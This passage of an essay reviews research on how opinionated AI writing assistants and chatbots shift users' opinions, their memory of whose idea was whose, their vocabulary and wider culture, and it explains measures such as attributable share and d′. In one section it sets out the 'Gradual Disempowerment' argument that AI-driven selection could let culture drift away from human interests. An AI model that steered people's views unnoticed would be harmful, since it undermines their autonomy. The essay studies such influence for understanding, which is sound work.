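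One possible reason is that a warning doesn't tell people what to correct. A participant who learns that the tool always argues against the death penalty knows she should discount its influence, but she has to work out how much of her present opinion came from it. If she thinks none of it did, she will leave her opinion alone. Some participants may also have had good reason to keep their new view. The Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment, which is relevant even if a biased program brought it up. The experiment can't distinguish people who kept a good argument from people who couldn't undo the effect of a bad one.

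### Reactive writing

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find out why people's attitudes shift, but listed three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because inconsistency is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from what they have written, as someone might conclude from her empty plate that she must have been hungry. Or the suggestions may just bring one side's points to mind. The first two explanations require a person to have written something one-sided. They could still apply to the participants who refused every suggestion, because those participants might have written about the suggested points in their own words.

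Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found evidence that people do this. They had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed each of them immediately while replaying the session on a screen. They call what they found "reactive writing" and divide it into three steps:

1. *Attention capture.* The writer pauses to think, a suggestion appears, and she reads it. As one participant put it, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."
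2. *Agreement-governed inclusion.* She decides whether she agrees with the suggestion, which takes less effort than thinking of something herself. Some participants accepted whatever didn't contradict them.
3. *Post-hoc personalisation.* She rewords the suggestion and adds examples from her own life, but usually keeps its main point.

When an AI suggests text, the writer asks whether she agrees with it instead of asking herself what she thinks. Honest answers to these two questions can lead to different essays. One participant planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Most people could agree with many true criticisms of social media as well as many true points in its favor, and which ones they write down may depend on which ones appear on the screen.

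People who resisted a suggestion sometimes still took up its topic. Two participants disagreed with their assistants and began arguing against the points the assistants raised. A third participant, a trained writer, typed as fast as possible so that no suggestion would have time to appear.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of them without AI. People with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds, compared with the 72 seconds or so expected from the pauses of people who wrote alone. Writers therefore seem to have spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions.

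The team then sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and keeping in touch with friends, and compared the two. The table gives separate results for the full essays and for only the words people typed themselves.

| | Whole essay | Words people typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times higher | 1.65 times higher |
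| Rise in a topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions rises by one percentage point | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |

Suppose that, without any suggestions, one person in five would write about addiction, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 1.65 raises the share to about 29%, and multiplying by 3.97 raises it to about 50%.

Part of this correlation probably arises because the assistant continued whatever people were writing, so someone who had already started on addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. The right-hand column includes people who accepted other suggestions, not only those who refused them all.

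The interviewees still felt in charge. One said the assistant hadn't influenced the essay, since the writer had rejected some of its suggestions. Another noticed moving away from a neutral position but didn't mind: "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Both were right that they could reject or edit any sentence, but they had no say in which sentences the assistant suggested. Boudreaux's phrase "agenda control" fits this.

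### Biases learned from an AI

In most of the experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), the AI gave only answers, without arguments like those the writing assistants offered, and people still picked up its bias.

Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. Individual answers were so inconsistent that the system could predict them better by exaggerating the slight overall lean toward "more sad".

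New participants then judged a set of faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answers, which people gave before they saw the AI's answer to that set. If these became more biased over 300 rounds, people had started to judge as the AI did, rather than just copying it. Other groups saw answers from people instead, or saw AI answers labelled as human or human answers labelled as AI.

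| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they saw | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | The AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The AI's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| A person's | The AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| A person's | A person's | No reliable change | No reliable change |

So both the AI's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI had an effect. The label made an even bigger difference to whether people changed an answer on the spot. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, but in 32% when the researchers told them that the person's answers came from an AI.

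In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. Each worked with three algorithms: one that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 points and one that made random errors. They again gave their own estimate first. With the biased algorithm, their estimates rose by about 2 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in a follow-up where people spent longer with a single algorithm.

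Glickman and Sharot calculated that the biased and accurate algorithms had influenced participants equally, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Participants may have been reporting how much each algorithm deserved to influence them instead of how much it had.

A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at these pictures, people became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

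### Why asking people doesn't settle it

Psychologists had reason to distrust such reports long before anyone wrote with an AI. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

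Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own judgements without having observed the cause. They choose a cause that sounds plausible, much as an onlooker would. Their explanation is right when the true cause is a plausible one, which it often is. This would explain the result with the dots, since an accurate algorithm is what ought to influence a sensible person. Mara may also be right when she tells the science teacher that the argument convinced her, but she would probably say so anyway, because an argument is a plausible cause.

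Being able to defend an opinion is also weak evidence that it is your own. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral questions, then used a conjuring trick to reverse two of the statements so that the form showed the opposite of what they had said. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

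Some of this has innocent explanations. Many people have no firm view on abstract moral principles, and they can reasonably trust a form in their own handwriting over their memory. But people produced the arguments easily, even though those arguments can't have been the reasons for their original answers. Mara's letter is a little like that form. Her name is at the bottom, she wrote some of the sentences, and she could explain any of the others if the school board asked.

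Even with perfect insight into her own mind, Mara might not know how much the assistant had influenced her, because she never spent that evening writing the letter alone and so has no comparison. Researchers can estimate the average effect by using a control group.

### Remembering whose idea it was

People may forget which ideas came from the assistant, because memory for where a thought came from (source memory) is often worse than memory for the thought itself. According to the leading theory, people infer the source of a memory from clues such as how vivid it is and whether they recall the effort of thinking of it. If the clues are weak, they go by how familiar the idea feels or how easy it is to process. People in brainstorming groups sometimes claim each other's ideas as their own without realising it, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism.

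Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether this also happens with a chatbot. They asked 184 people for five ideas, each one to three words long, on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about every idea. A chatbot helped each participant with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they hadn't worked on, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from.

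Participants were best at identifying the source of ideas that they had both thought of and written up alone. Their odds of being right were 86% lower if the idea was theirs but the chatbot had helped with the sentence, and 95% lower if the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence. Using the chatbot for both caused less confusion than these mixed cases.

The percentages are reductions in the odds of being right, so a 95% reduction doesn't mean that people were right only 5% of the time. If someone correctly identified 95% of the ideas she had worked on alone, her odds of being right would be 19 to 1. Cutting those odds by 86% would leave her right about 73% of the time, and cutting them by 95% would leave her right about 49% of the time.

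Part of the difference may come from how people guess. A person who can't remember where any of the ideas came from and always answers "mine" will be right about all of her own ideas and wrong about all of the chatbot's, even though she remembers both equally badly. Zindulka and colleagues report that a computational model of source memory supported their results. In either case, if a journal or a court asked her which ideas came from an AI, she would give a false answer and probably not realise it, since participants overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

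Mara is like the participants who did worst, because the assistant supplied the idea and she elaborated it with the story of her poetry unit. By the summer, she may sincerely remember working the argument out herself while she was putting the poems away. But the participants had to keep track of 40 small ideas about problems somebody else had chosen. A letter that changed Mara's mind about her own job should be easier to remember.

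### How far the experiments reach

In all the experiments that measured a shift in opinion from co-writing, the researchers had told the assistant which side to take. In the 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. The researchers chose a strong bias to see what such a tool could do, so the results don't show how an ordinary user is affected by an ordinary assistant, which may be more even-handed and have less effect.

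An AI assistant can have a bias that nobody intended. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about their own cultures with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles of writing, though apparently nobody had instructed the assistant to promote them. The study measured how people wrote, not what they believed, so it is only indirect evidence about opinions.

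The follow-ups were also short, with people giving their final opinions soon after writing even in the experiment that began weeks earlier. How long the shift lasts may depend on what causes it. If the suggestions only bring one side's points to mind, the shift might fade within days as people think of other points. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, it might last longer, particularly for someone like Mara, who has signed her letter and sent it to a school board. Daily use could strengthen the effect, or people could learn to notice that the suggestions favor one side. Among the 19 interviewees, some began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end, while three grew increasingly irritated.

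The models in these experiments are old. Today's models write better, and the interviewees already took GPT-3's polished sentences as a sign that it knew the subject. Unlike the participants in these experiments, Mara asked for a whole draft and read it through. Bhat and colleagues are unsure whether reactive writing occurs with chatbots, which don't interrupt people mid-sentence. Mara may have thought about the argument more carefully than someone who accepted suggestions with the tab key, or she may have started even further from her own ideas because she had written nothing before the draft arrived.

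### What a feeling of control is worth

Unnoticed influence isn't always harmful, as in the example of the hidden pretzel messages. The people who got better at judging dots and those who got worse both learned from an algorithm's answers, and only the quality of the answers differed. One of Bhat's interviewees would never have thought of misinformation without a suggestion, and misinformation is surely relevant to whether social media is good for society.

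Suggestions can also work against a prejudice. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes a study in which an AI writing tool countered stereotypes of women at work through the words it suggested for describing a female candidate. The results were mixed, because people also became less likely to say they would enjoy working with her.

The experiments undermine the common defence that an opinion must be one's own because one felt in control while forming it. That feeling would be good evidence if people lost it when something steered them. But Bhat's interviewees still felt in control while the assistant was choosing their topics, and most people in the larger experiments saw no influence even though their group's opinions had moved. The feeling seems about as likely whether or not an assistant has influenced someone, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's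 estimate of whether they were influenced. Feeling pushed around isn't good evidence of lost autonomy either, since the interviewees who complained most about the suggestions were among those who resisted them hardest.

A written record is better evidence of what a person thought before using AI than their own feeling about it. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. The note would also let him check later what he used to think. Mara has no such note. If the science teacher asks what she thought of testing before she opened the assistant, she will have to rely on her memory, and the 2023 experiment suggests that it may have changed along with her opinion.

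## Tracing an idea from a machine through a population

Mara can't reliably remember what she thought of testing before she opened the assistant, and her two colleagues don't know an assistant was involved. But a researcher could measure how far the assistant had changed opinion among teachers without relying on their memories, by comparing groups that had a machine at the start of the chain with similar groups that didn't. The comparison would show where an idea came from and how far it had spread, but not whether anyone held it for good reasons.

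### A machine's discovery over five generations

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, made such a comparison with 1,155 people and a puzzle. Each player made ten moves through a network of twelve nodes joined by arrows, and each arrow added points, subtracted points or left the score unchanged. Players could see only the arrows leading from their current node. A player who always took the best immediate reward could collect at most 2,000 points, 200 per move. The arrows worth 400 lay beyond three losses of 50, so a player who accepted those losses first could reach 2,650.

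People avoid losses, and hardly anyone tried this strategy. A simple learning program found it, partly because it could practise on 1,000 networks in the five minutes a person needed for six.

The researchers assigned people at random to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one as a teacher and watched replays of that teacher's moves. Players knew that a teacher might be a machine, but not which teachers were.

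In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% of players chose a machine as their teacher. By the fifth, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine. The machines' strategy lasted to the end in 9 of the 15 mixed populations. In the other six, somebody in the second generation learned it, but later players lost it. Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy unaided, and four others learned it from that person.

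The mixed populations' lead over the human-only ones shrank from about 405 points per network in the second generation to 229 in the fifth. The fifth-generation players still benefited from machines that neither they nor their teachers had ever watched.

Many of them also understood the strategy. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of players described it in writing (39.8% on average), compared with 1.9% in the human-only populations. Only 2.7% of the same players had described it before watching a teacher. Players saw the previous generation's moves but not its written descriptions, so they had to work out the principle themselves, much as Sperber's listeners rebuild a thought from somebody's words. Copying the moves wouldn't have been enough, since nobody met the same network twice. One player advised others to "take a hit early" and said they had tried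 another way, but their teacher's method was best.

So an idea can start with a machine and pass through several people to someone who can explain it, apply it to a new case and see from her own score that it works. On most accounts of autonomy, these players lost no autonomy by learning it.

The evidence is weaker for the majority who didn't describe the strategy. Some of them may have used it without being able to describe it. Describing the strategy didn't prove that a player had mastered it, either. In the human-only populations, 5.8% of first-generation players wrote about accepting losses, but none of them played well enough to count as having found the strategy. A player could also know that early losses lead to larger gains later without knowing how the network was built.

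Brinkmann and colleagues also designed the puzzle so that this could happen, adjusting it over ten rounds of pilot studies. In the first round, people couldn't repeat the strategy even after seeing it, and in a later, simpler version, too many people found it for themselves. In the final version, the strategy was too hard for nearly everyone to discover but easy enough to learn. We therefore can't infer from the result of 9 out of 15 how often machine ideas last in ordinary life.

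It also mattered that players could see who was doing well. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners picked their teachers at random. Mara and her colleagues have no scores showing how often their opinions on education have been right. Her argument also wasn't hard to discover, since critics of testing had been making it for decades.

### The attributable share

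To put a number on a machine's contribution, we need two rates. Let p1 be the rate at which people hold an idea when the machine is there, and p0 the rate among similar people when it isn't. The *attributable share* is the fraction of the people holding the idea who would not hold it if the machine had been absent:

attributable share = (p1 − p0) / p1

Both rates have to use the same criterion. The supplement to Brinkmann's paper tests all 30 populations by whether the best player in the last generation averaged more than 2,000 points. Nine of the 15 mixed populations and one of the 15 human-only populations passed. Counting the populations that had the strategy also gives nine and one, but the nine mixed populations kept it through every generation, while the human-only population had it only for a while. Using the 2,000-point test, p1 is 9/15, or 0.60, p0 is 1/15, or about 0.07, and the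 attributable share is 0.89. This means that about eight of the nine mixed populations would have finished without the strategy if there had been no machines.

That figure is a share of populations. For individual players in the later generations who could describe the strategy, the same formula gives (39.8 − 1.9) / 39.8, or 0.95. The population figure is uncertain because it comes from only thirty populations. Its rough 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.98, and it would have been 0.78 if one more human-only population had ended with the strategy.

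The share will be much lower for an argument that people can easily find elsewhere. Suppose an education authority gives Mara's assistant to a random half of its schools. A year later, 40% of the teachers in those schools believe that scores stop measuring what pupils know, compared with 30% in the other schools. The attributable share is (40 − 30) / 40, or 25%.

The chance that Mara owes her belief to the assistant is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the *probability of necessity*. It is the probability that someone who met the machine and holds the idea would not have held it without meeting the machine. It equals the attributable share, here 25%, if two conditions hold.

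The first is that exposure was random, or as good as random. If teachers had chosen whether to use the assistant, those who already disliked tests might have been more likely to use it, to get help with a letter of complaint. The belief would then be more common among users than non-users even if the assistant had never convinced anyone.

The second is that exposure never prevents anyone from adopting the idea. Suppose 30 of 100 teachers would have come to hold the belief without the assistant. The assistant convinces 20 others, but puts off 10 of the original 30, because its smug prose makes them doubt the argument. Of the 40 teachers who end up with the belief, 20, or half, hold it because of the assistant. The formula still gives 25%, because it uses only the net gain of 10. When exposure is random, the attributable share is therefore the lowest value that the probability of necessity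 could have.

Even if both conditions hold, 25% is an average for teachers we know nothing else about. Mara had no firm view beforehand, so the rates among teachers who also had none would be a better guide to her case.

The authority in this example was right to randomise schools rather than individual teachers. If it had randomised teachers, and Mara had been given the assistant but the science teacher across the table had not, he would have counted as someone without it, even though he got its argument through her. Conversations like theirs would have raised p0 and made the assistant look less influential than it was. Brinkmann's populations never met, so this problem didn't arise.

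An idea can also come from a machine in every case and still have an attributable share of zero, as it would if the union's leaflet would soon have convinced all the same teachers anyway. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language, defining machine-attributable change as the difference between the language in circulation and what would have circulated without machines. If people take from a machine only what they would have said anyway, that difference is zero, and only records of where each text came from could show the machine's part.

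### People who never met the machine

Mara convinced two colleagues, and either of them might convince somebody else. Suppose a machine directly convinces S people, and each person who carries the idea goes on to convince R others on average. The first group convinces S × R people, who convince S × R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total comes to

S / (1 − R)

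With S = 1,000 and R = 0.5, the rounds are 1,000, 500, 250 and so on, for a total of 2,000 carriers. Half of them got the idea from another person and never used the machine.

R can be 0.5 even if most people keep the idea to themselves, for example if one carrier in four convinces two others, as Mara did. R is also the fraction of all carriers who got the idea second-hand, as the table shows for S = 1,000.

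| R | Total carriers | Convinced by another person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 90% |

Small errors in R matter a lot near the bottom of the table, where raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total. If R is 1 or more, the formula doesn't apply, and the idea keeps spreading until few people are left to convince.

The formula assumes that R stays the same from one round to the next, but R may fall. Mara told the story of her poetry unit with some feeling, and a colleague who retells it may be less persuasive. The formula also counts everyone the chain convinced, including people who would soon have met the argument elsewhere, so the total can be larger than the number of people who hold the belief because of the machine.

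The education authority could estimate R from its experiment. Suppose schools with the assistant end up with 600 more believers than schools without it, and 300 of those 600 are teachers who never used the assistant. Then about half of the spread was second-hand, and R is about 0.5. If researchers only surveyed people about whether they got their opinion from an AI, they would miss those 300 teachers. They would also miss some of the users, because people remember poorly which ideas came from a chatbot.

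### AI's favourite words

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that language passes from machines into human speech concerns single words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared scientific abstracts written by people with versions edited by ChatGPT to find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then looked for these words in more than 737,000 hours of podcasts, using a classifier to keep only conversations that sounded unscripted. Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing because speakers have to come up with their own words, while a writer can paste in words she would never use herself.

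They estimated p0 for each word from a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below this estimate.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
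| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

An increase of 44% means that for every 100 episodes that would have contained the word anyway, 144 did. The attributable share is therefore 44/144, or about 31%. The 95% interval for the increase ran from 22% to 63%, which puts the share between 18% and 39%. The result for education was not quite significant at the usual level, and the rise across all topics was weak.

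The second column violates Pearl's second condition. As people learned that "delve" was a mark of ChatGPT's prose, some probably began to avoid a word they would otherwise have used. The formula then gives a negative number, which can't be a proportion. Avoidance may not be the only reason for the decline, because OpenAI also made a newer model free around the same time.

The result doesn't depend on this one word. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts than expected and 8 became less common. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. When the team repeated the analysis with invented ChatGPT release dates earlier than the real one, there was no overall rise in these words.

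Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym.

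Those rates would give an attributable share of 60%, which is probably too high if the comparison is with having no chatbot. The players in the 23% group had just been hearing the other word, which may have pushed them below their usual rate. A third group that played without a chatbot would have shown that usual rate. The experiment does show that a few minutes with a chatbot can change which words people use, at least for the next few minutes.

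The podcasts can't show how the words reached each speaker. One may have used ChatGPT every day, while another may have picked up "meticulous" from a colleague's emails. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found a smaller shift in word use in machine-learning conference talks than in written abstracts. It also makes a similar point about papers, that a researcher who has read enough prose in the style of a language model may begin to write that way herself.

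Written text is even harder to interpret. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that in news writing, words associated with AI became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8 between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of comparable words fell by 4.5%. Some journalists may have absorbed the words into their own vocabulary, but others may have pasted them in or left them in an AI draft without adopting them.

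### From words to beliefs

A podcaster can start saying "delve" without accepting any claim a chatbot made. She uses the word roughly as she used "look into", and she may disagree with everything the chatbot told her. A search for the assistant's phrases would also miss the colleague with the anxious son, because she argues in her own words for the belief she got through Mara.

Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible evidence of machine influence on language as a ladder. The bottom rung is word frequency, where they consider the evidence substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English. Set phrases and document structure come next, and evidence of influence on these is starting to appear. The framing of issues and the arguments people use are higher up, and for these they find only single-session experiments, such as the co-writing study by Jakesch and colleagues. They find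 no evidence yet for the top rung, which is changes in the concepts people use and in the conclusions people treat as following from those concepts.

They think the word studies matter because a word can work as a tracer. If people pick up a machine's vocabulary and use it unprompted, they might pick up its arguments in the same way. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but words and beliefs face different obstacles. People don't ask for evidence before they use "meticulous", and they have no loyalty to "careful" that would stop them. A listener will weigh a claim about school tests against what she already thinks, but the claim may also give her a reason to repeat it, which an adjective can't do.

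Researchers could follow beliefs by tracing arguments instead of words. The education authority might give some schools an assistant that raises one sound argument against testing, give others an assistant that raises a different one, and give a third group none. It could then ask teachers who had never used an assistant what they thought of testing and why. Readers would sort the answers by argument, regardless of wording. If the first argument turned up mostly in the first group of schools, it must have spread from the assistant through people like Mara. The third group would show how often teachers think of each argument without help.

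### Go after AlphaGo

The spread of whole ideas is easier to trace in the board game Go than in most fields, because professional players leave a record of every move. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the world champion Lee Sedol. The program calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its most famous move. Strong programs became available to the public the following year, and players began to study with them.

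*Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions had been fairly stable before the new Go programs appeared. It then rose by about half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Shin and colleagues used players serving in the South Korean army as a comparison group. These players had no access to the programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access improved. The army presumably didn't call people up because of how they played Go, so exposure to the programs was about as close to random as it gets outside an experiment.

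Whether players adopted the machines' ideas is a separate question from whether they improved. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison of 300 years of human games with the moves that a program similar to AlphaGo's successor would have chosen. Agreement between the two rose steeply from 2017, but it had been rising long before that, when there was no such program to copy. People and machines were trying to solve the same problem, so both could find the same good moves. A player who makes the machine's move today may have copied it from the machine, copied it from someone who did, or worked it out independently.

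Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in the mix of opening moves. This is consistent with the other studies, since better decisions can come later in the game, and programs might teach people when to use an opening they already knew. His data also include an earlier case of influence by a person. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move in a popular sequence. The move had a respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards.

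### Contagion or shared tastes

Human players' choices increasingly matched a program's before the program existed, so similarity alone can't show that an idea has spread. The same problem arises between people, where it is harder to detect.

People choose friends who are like them, so friends can adopt the same idea without passing it to each other. Suppose a researcher maps friendships in 20 schools and finds that teachers whose friends turned against testing in March often did so themselves in April. The idea could have passed from friend to friend, but each teacher could also have changed her mind after reading the same newspaper article, without ever discussing it. Teachers who hate paperwork may eat lunch together, and they may also be quick to accept any argument against tests.

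*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) shows how general this difficulty is. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other. If a trait affects both whom people befriend and what they adopt, and researchers haven't measured it, they usually can't separate contagion from shared tastes by observing who adopted what. Knowing who adopted first doesn't solve the problem, because the trait may also affect how soon a person adopts. One teacher may have changed her mind in March and her friend in April because the first hated paperwork a little more.

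With AI systems, both friends may also have asked the same chatbot. For the same reason, it is unclear how far the Spiral Personas spread from user to user. A researcher who treated every pair of friends who share an idea as a case of persuasion would overestimate R and underestimate S.

Researchers can solve the problem by randomly assigning who is exposed to the AI and then studying those people's friends, as the authority's experiment does with schools. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) randomised exposure in chains of people who never met. More than 800 volunteers thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, after seeing examples. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label identifying them as AI ideas. The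 rest came from earlier volunteers in the same condition, so one person's idea could influence the next person's.

Seeing many AI examples didn't make people's ideas more creative, as scored by a model trained on human ratings. It did make the ideas more different from one another, and the differences grew faster as the chains went on. Someone who looked for AI's influence only in ideas becoming more alike would have missed it here. Other experiments have found that ideas do become more alike when people write or brainstorm with a chatbot. The volunteers in this experiment only glanced at a few AI ideas mixed in with other people's, which may explain the difference.

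Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured how far individuals adopted the AI's ideas, by calculating how close in meaning each person's answer was to the most similar AI example they were shown. Shared tastes can inflate this measure. If ChatGPT suggests turning a tyre into a swing, a woman who had a tyre swing as a child will look like an adopter, even if she would have given the same answer without seeing any examples. Comparing her answer with AI ideas she hadn't seen would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

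Labelling ideas as AI-generated affected how much volunteers adopted them, but only among those who didn't consider themselves creative. People also seemed to borrow more from labelled AI ideas when the object was difficult, though this is speculative because there were only five objects.

### Culture that needs people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't run without people. Culture needed people to make up songs, arguments and customs, and other people to like them enough to pass them on. An idea that ruined everyone who took it up would eventually have no one left to spread it. If AI systems do more of the making, choosing and passing on, that check weakens, and culture could drift away from what is good for people without anyone intending it.

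Brinkmann's experiment supports the first step of this argument by showing that a machine can add something to a culture that people would almost never have found, and that the addition can outlast the machine. It fits the later steps less well, because people did all the choosing after the first generation, chose by score, and ended up better off. The history of "delve" also fits those steps less well, since speakers seem to have dropped the word once they associated it with ChatGPT. In both cases, people's choices acted as a check on what the machine had introduced. That check may work less well for opinions, which don't come with a score and are harder to recognise as a machine's.

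The worrying case is when machines do the selecting, and there is a little evidence about it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts along chains of 100 relays, each done by an AI system. Of 26 details in a short news story about library repairs, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Texts that started out confident or doubtful ended up moderately confident, and emotional ones became flat.

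With no person in the chain, the model's tendencies determined what lasted. The setup made some of this likely, because every step used the instruction to share "the important parts" and every link was a copy of the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. A chain of people given the same instruction might lose even more. But human readers at the end found the relayed texts more credible and more polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them. If that is typical, readers' preferences might reinforce the model's filtering instead of correcting it.

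None of this shows that culture is drifting away from human interests. A more direct test could combine the two experiments, with machines choosing what to pass on in some populations and people choosing in others. After several generations, the researchers could check whether people were worse off in the populations where machines had chosen.

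## Testing whether a belief is held for reasons

Suppose the education authority's experiment shows that the assistant convinced 100 teachers who would otherwise have had no view about test scores. That number would be the same whether they all checked the argument against their pupils' work or all accepted it without checking. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change something that bears on the claim and see whether the belief changes too.

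Researchers have five main ways to test whether a person holds a belief for reasons. They can vary the quality of the argument, withdraw the evidence, reveal the source, ask for reasons and raise new objections, or retest the person some weeks later without the AI. Each method can mislead in a different way.

### Varying the quality of the argument

The researcher gives similar people arguments for the same claim, matched in length and tone, and decides at random who gets a sound one and who gets one with a flaw. *Reason-sensitivity* is the difference in how often people accept the claim:

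reason-sensitivity = acceptance given good support − acceptance given bad support

Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. A high score shows that the quality of the argument affects what people believe, though they may not be able to say what was wrong with the bad argument.

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their reason-sensitivity was 12.9 percentage points.

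That figure partly reflects how willing they were to accept any advice, because two rates near 100% can't be far apart. Psychologists allow for this with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). They assume that each piece of advice gives a person some impression of how good it is, and that she accepts it if it seems good enough. Her impressions of good and bad advice form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. If she becomes more lenient, she accepts more advice of both kinds, but d′ can stay the same.

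To calculate d′, we convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract. The z-score is about 1.45 for 92.7% and 0.83 for 79.8%, so d′ is about 0.62. Zero would mean that people couldn't tell good advice from bad at all. Someone with a d′ of 0.62 who was neither lenient nor strict would accept about 62% of good advice and 38% of bad, a gap of 24 points. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than we would conclude from the 12.9-point gap, but still not well. A d′ of 3 would mean accepting about 93% of good advice and 7% of bad. We calculated 0.62 from everyone's pooled answers, which tends to make d′ too low if some people are more lenient than others.

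We can't tell from either number how far people surrendered their judgement unless we know how they would have answered alone. Suppose a participant answers every puzzle before she opens the chatbot and never changes her answer. If she does as well as the people who worked alone, she gets 45.8% of the puzzles right, so she seems to "follow" 45.8% of the chatbot's right answers. The chatbot's wrong answers are the tempting ones, so she might give the same wrong answers herself and seem to follow up to 54.2% of them. Her reason-sensitivity could then be as low as −8.4 points (45.8 − 54.2), although the chatbot had no effect on her.

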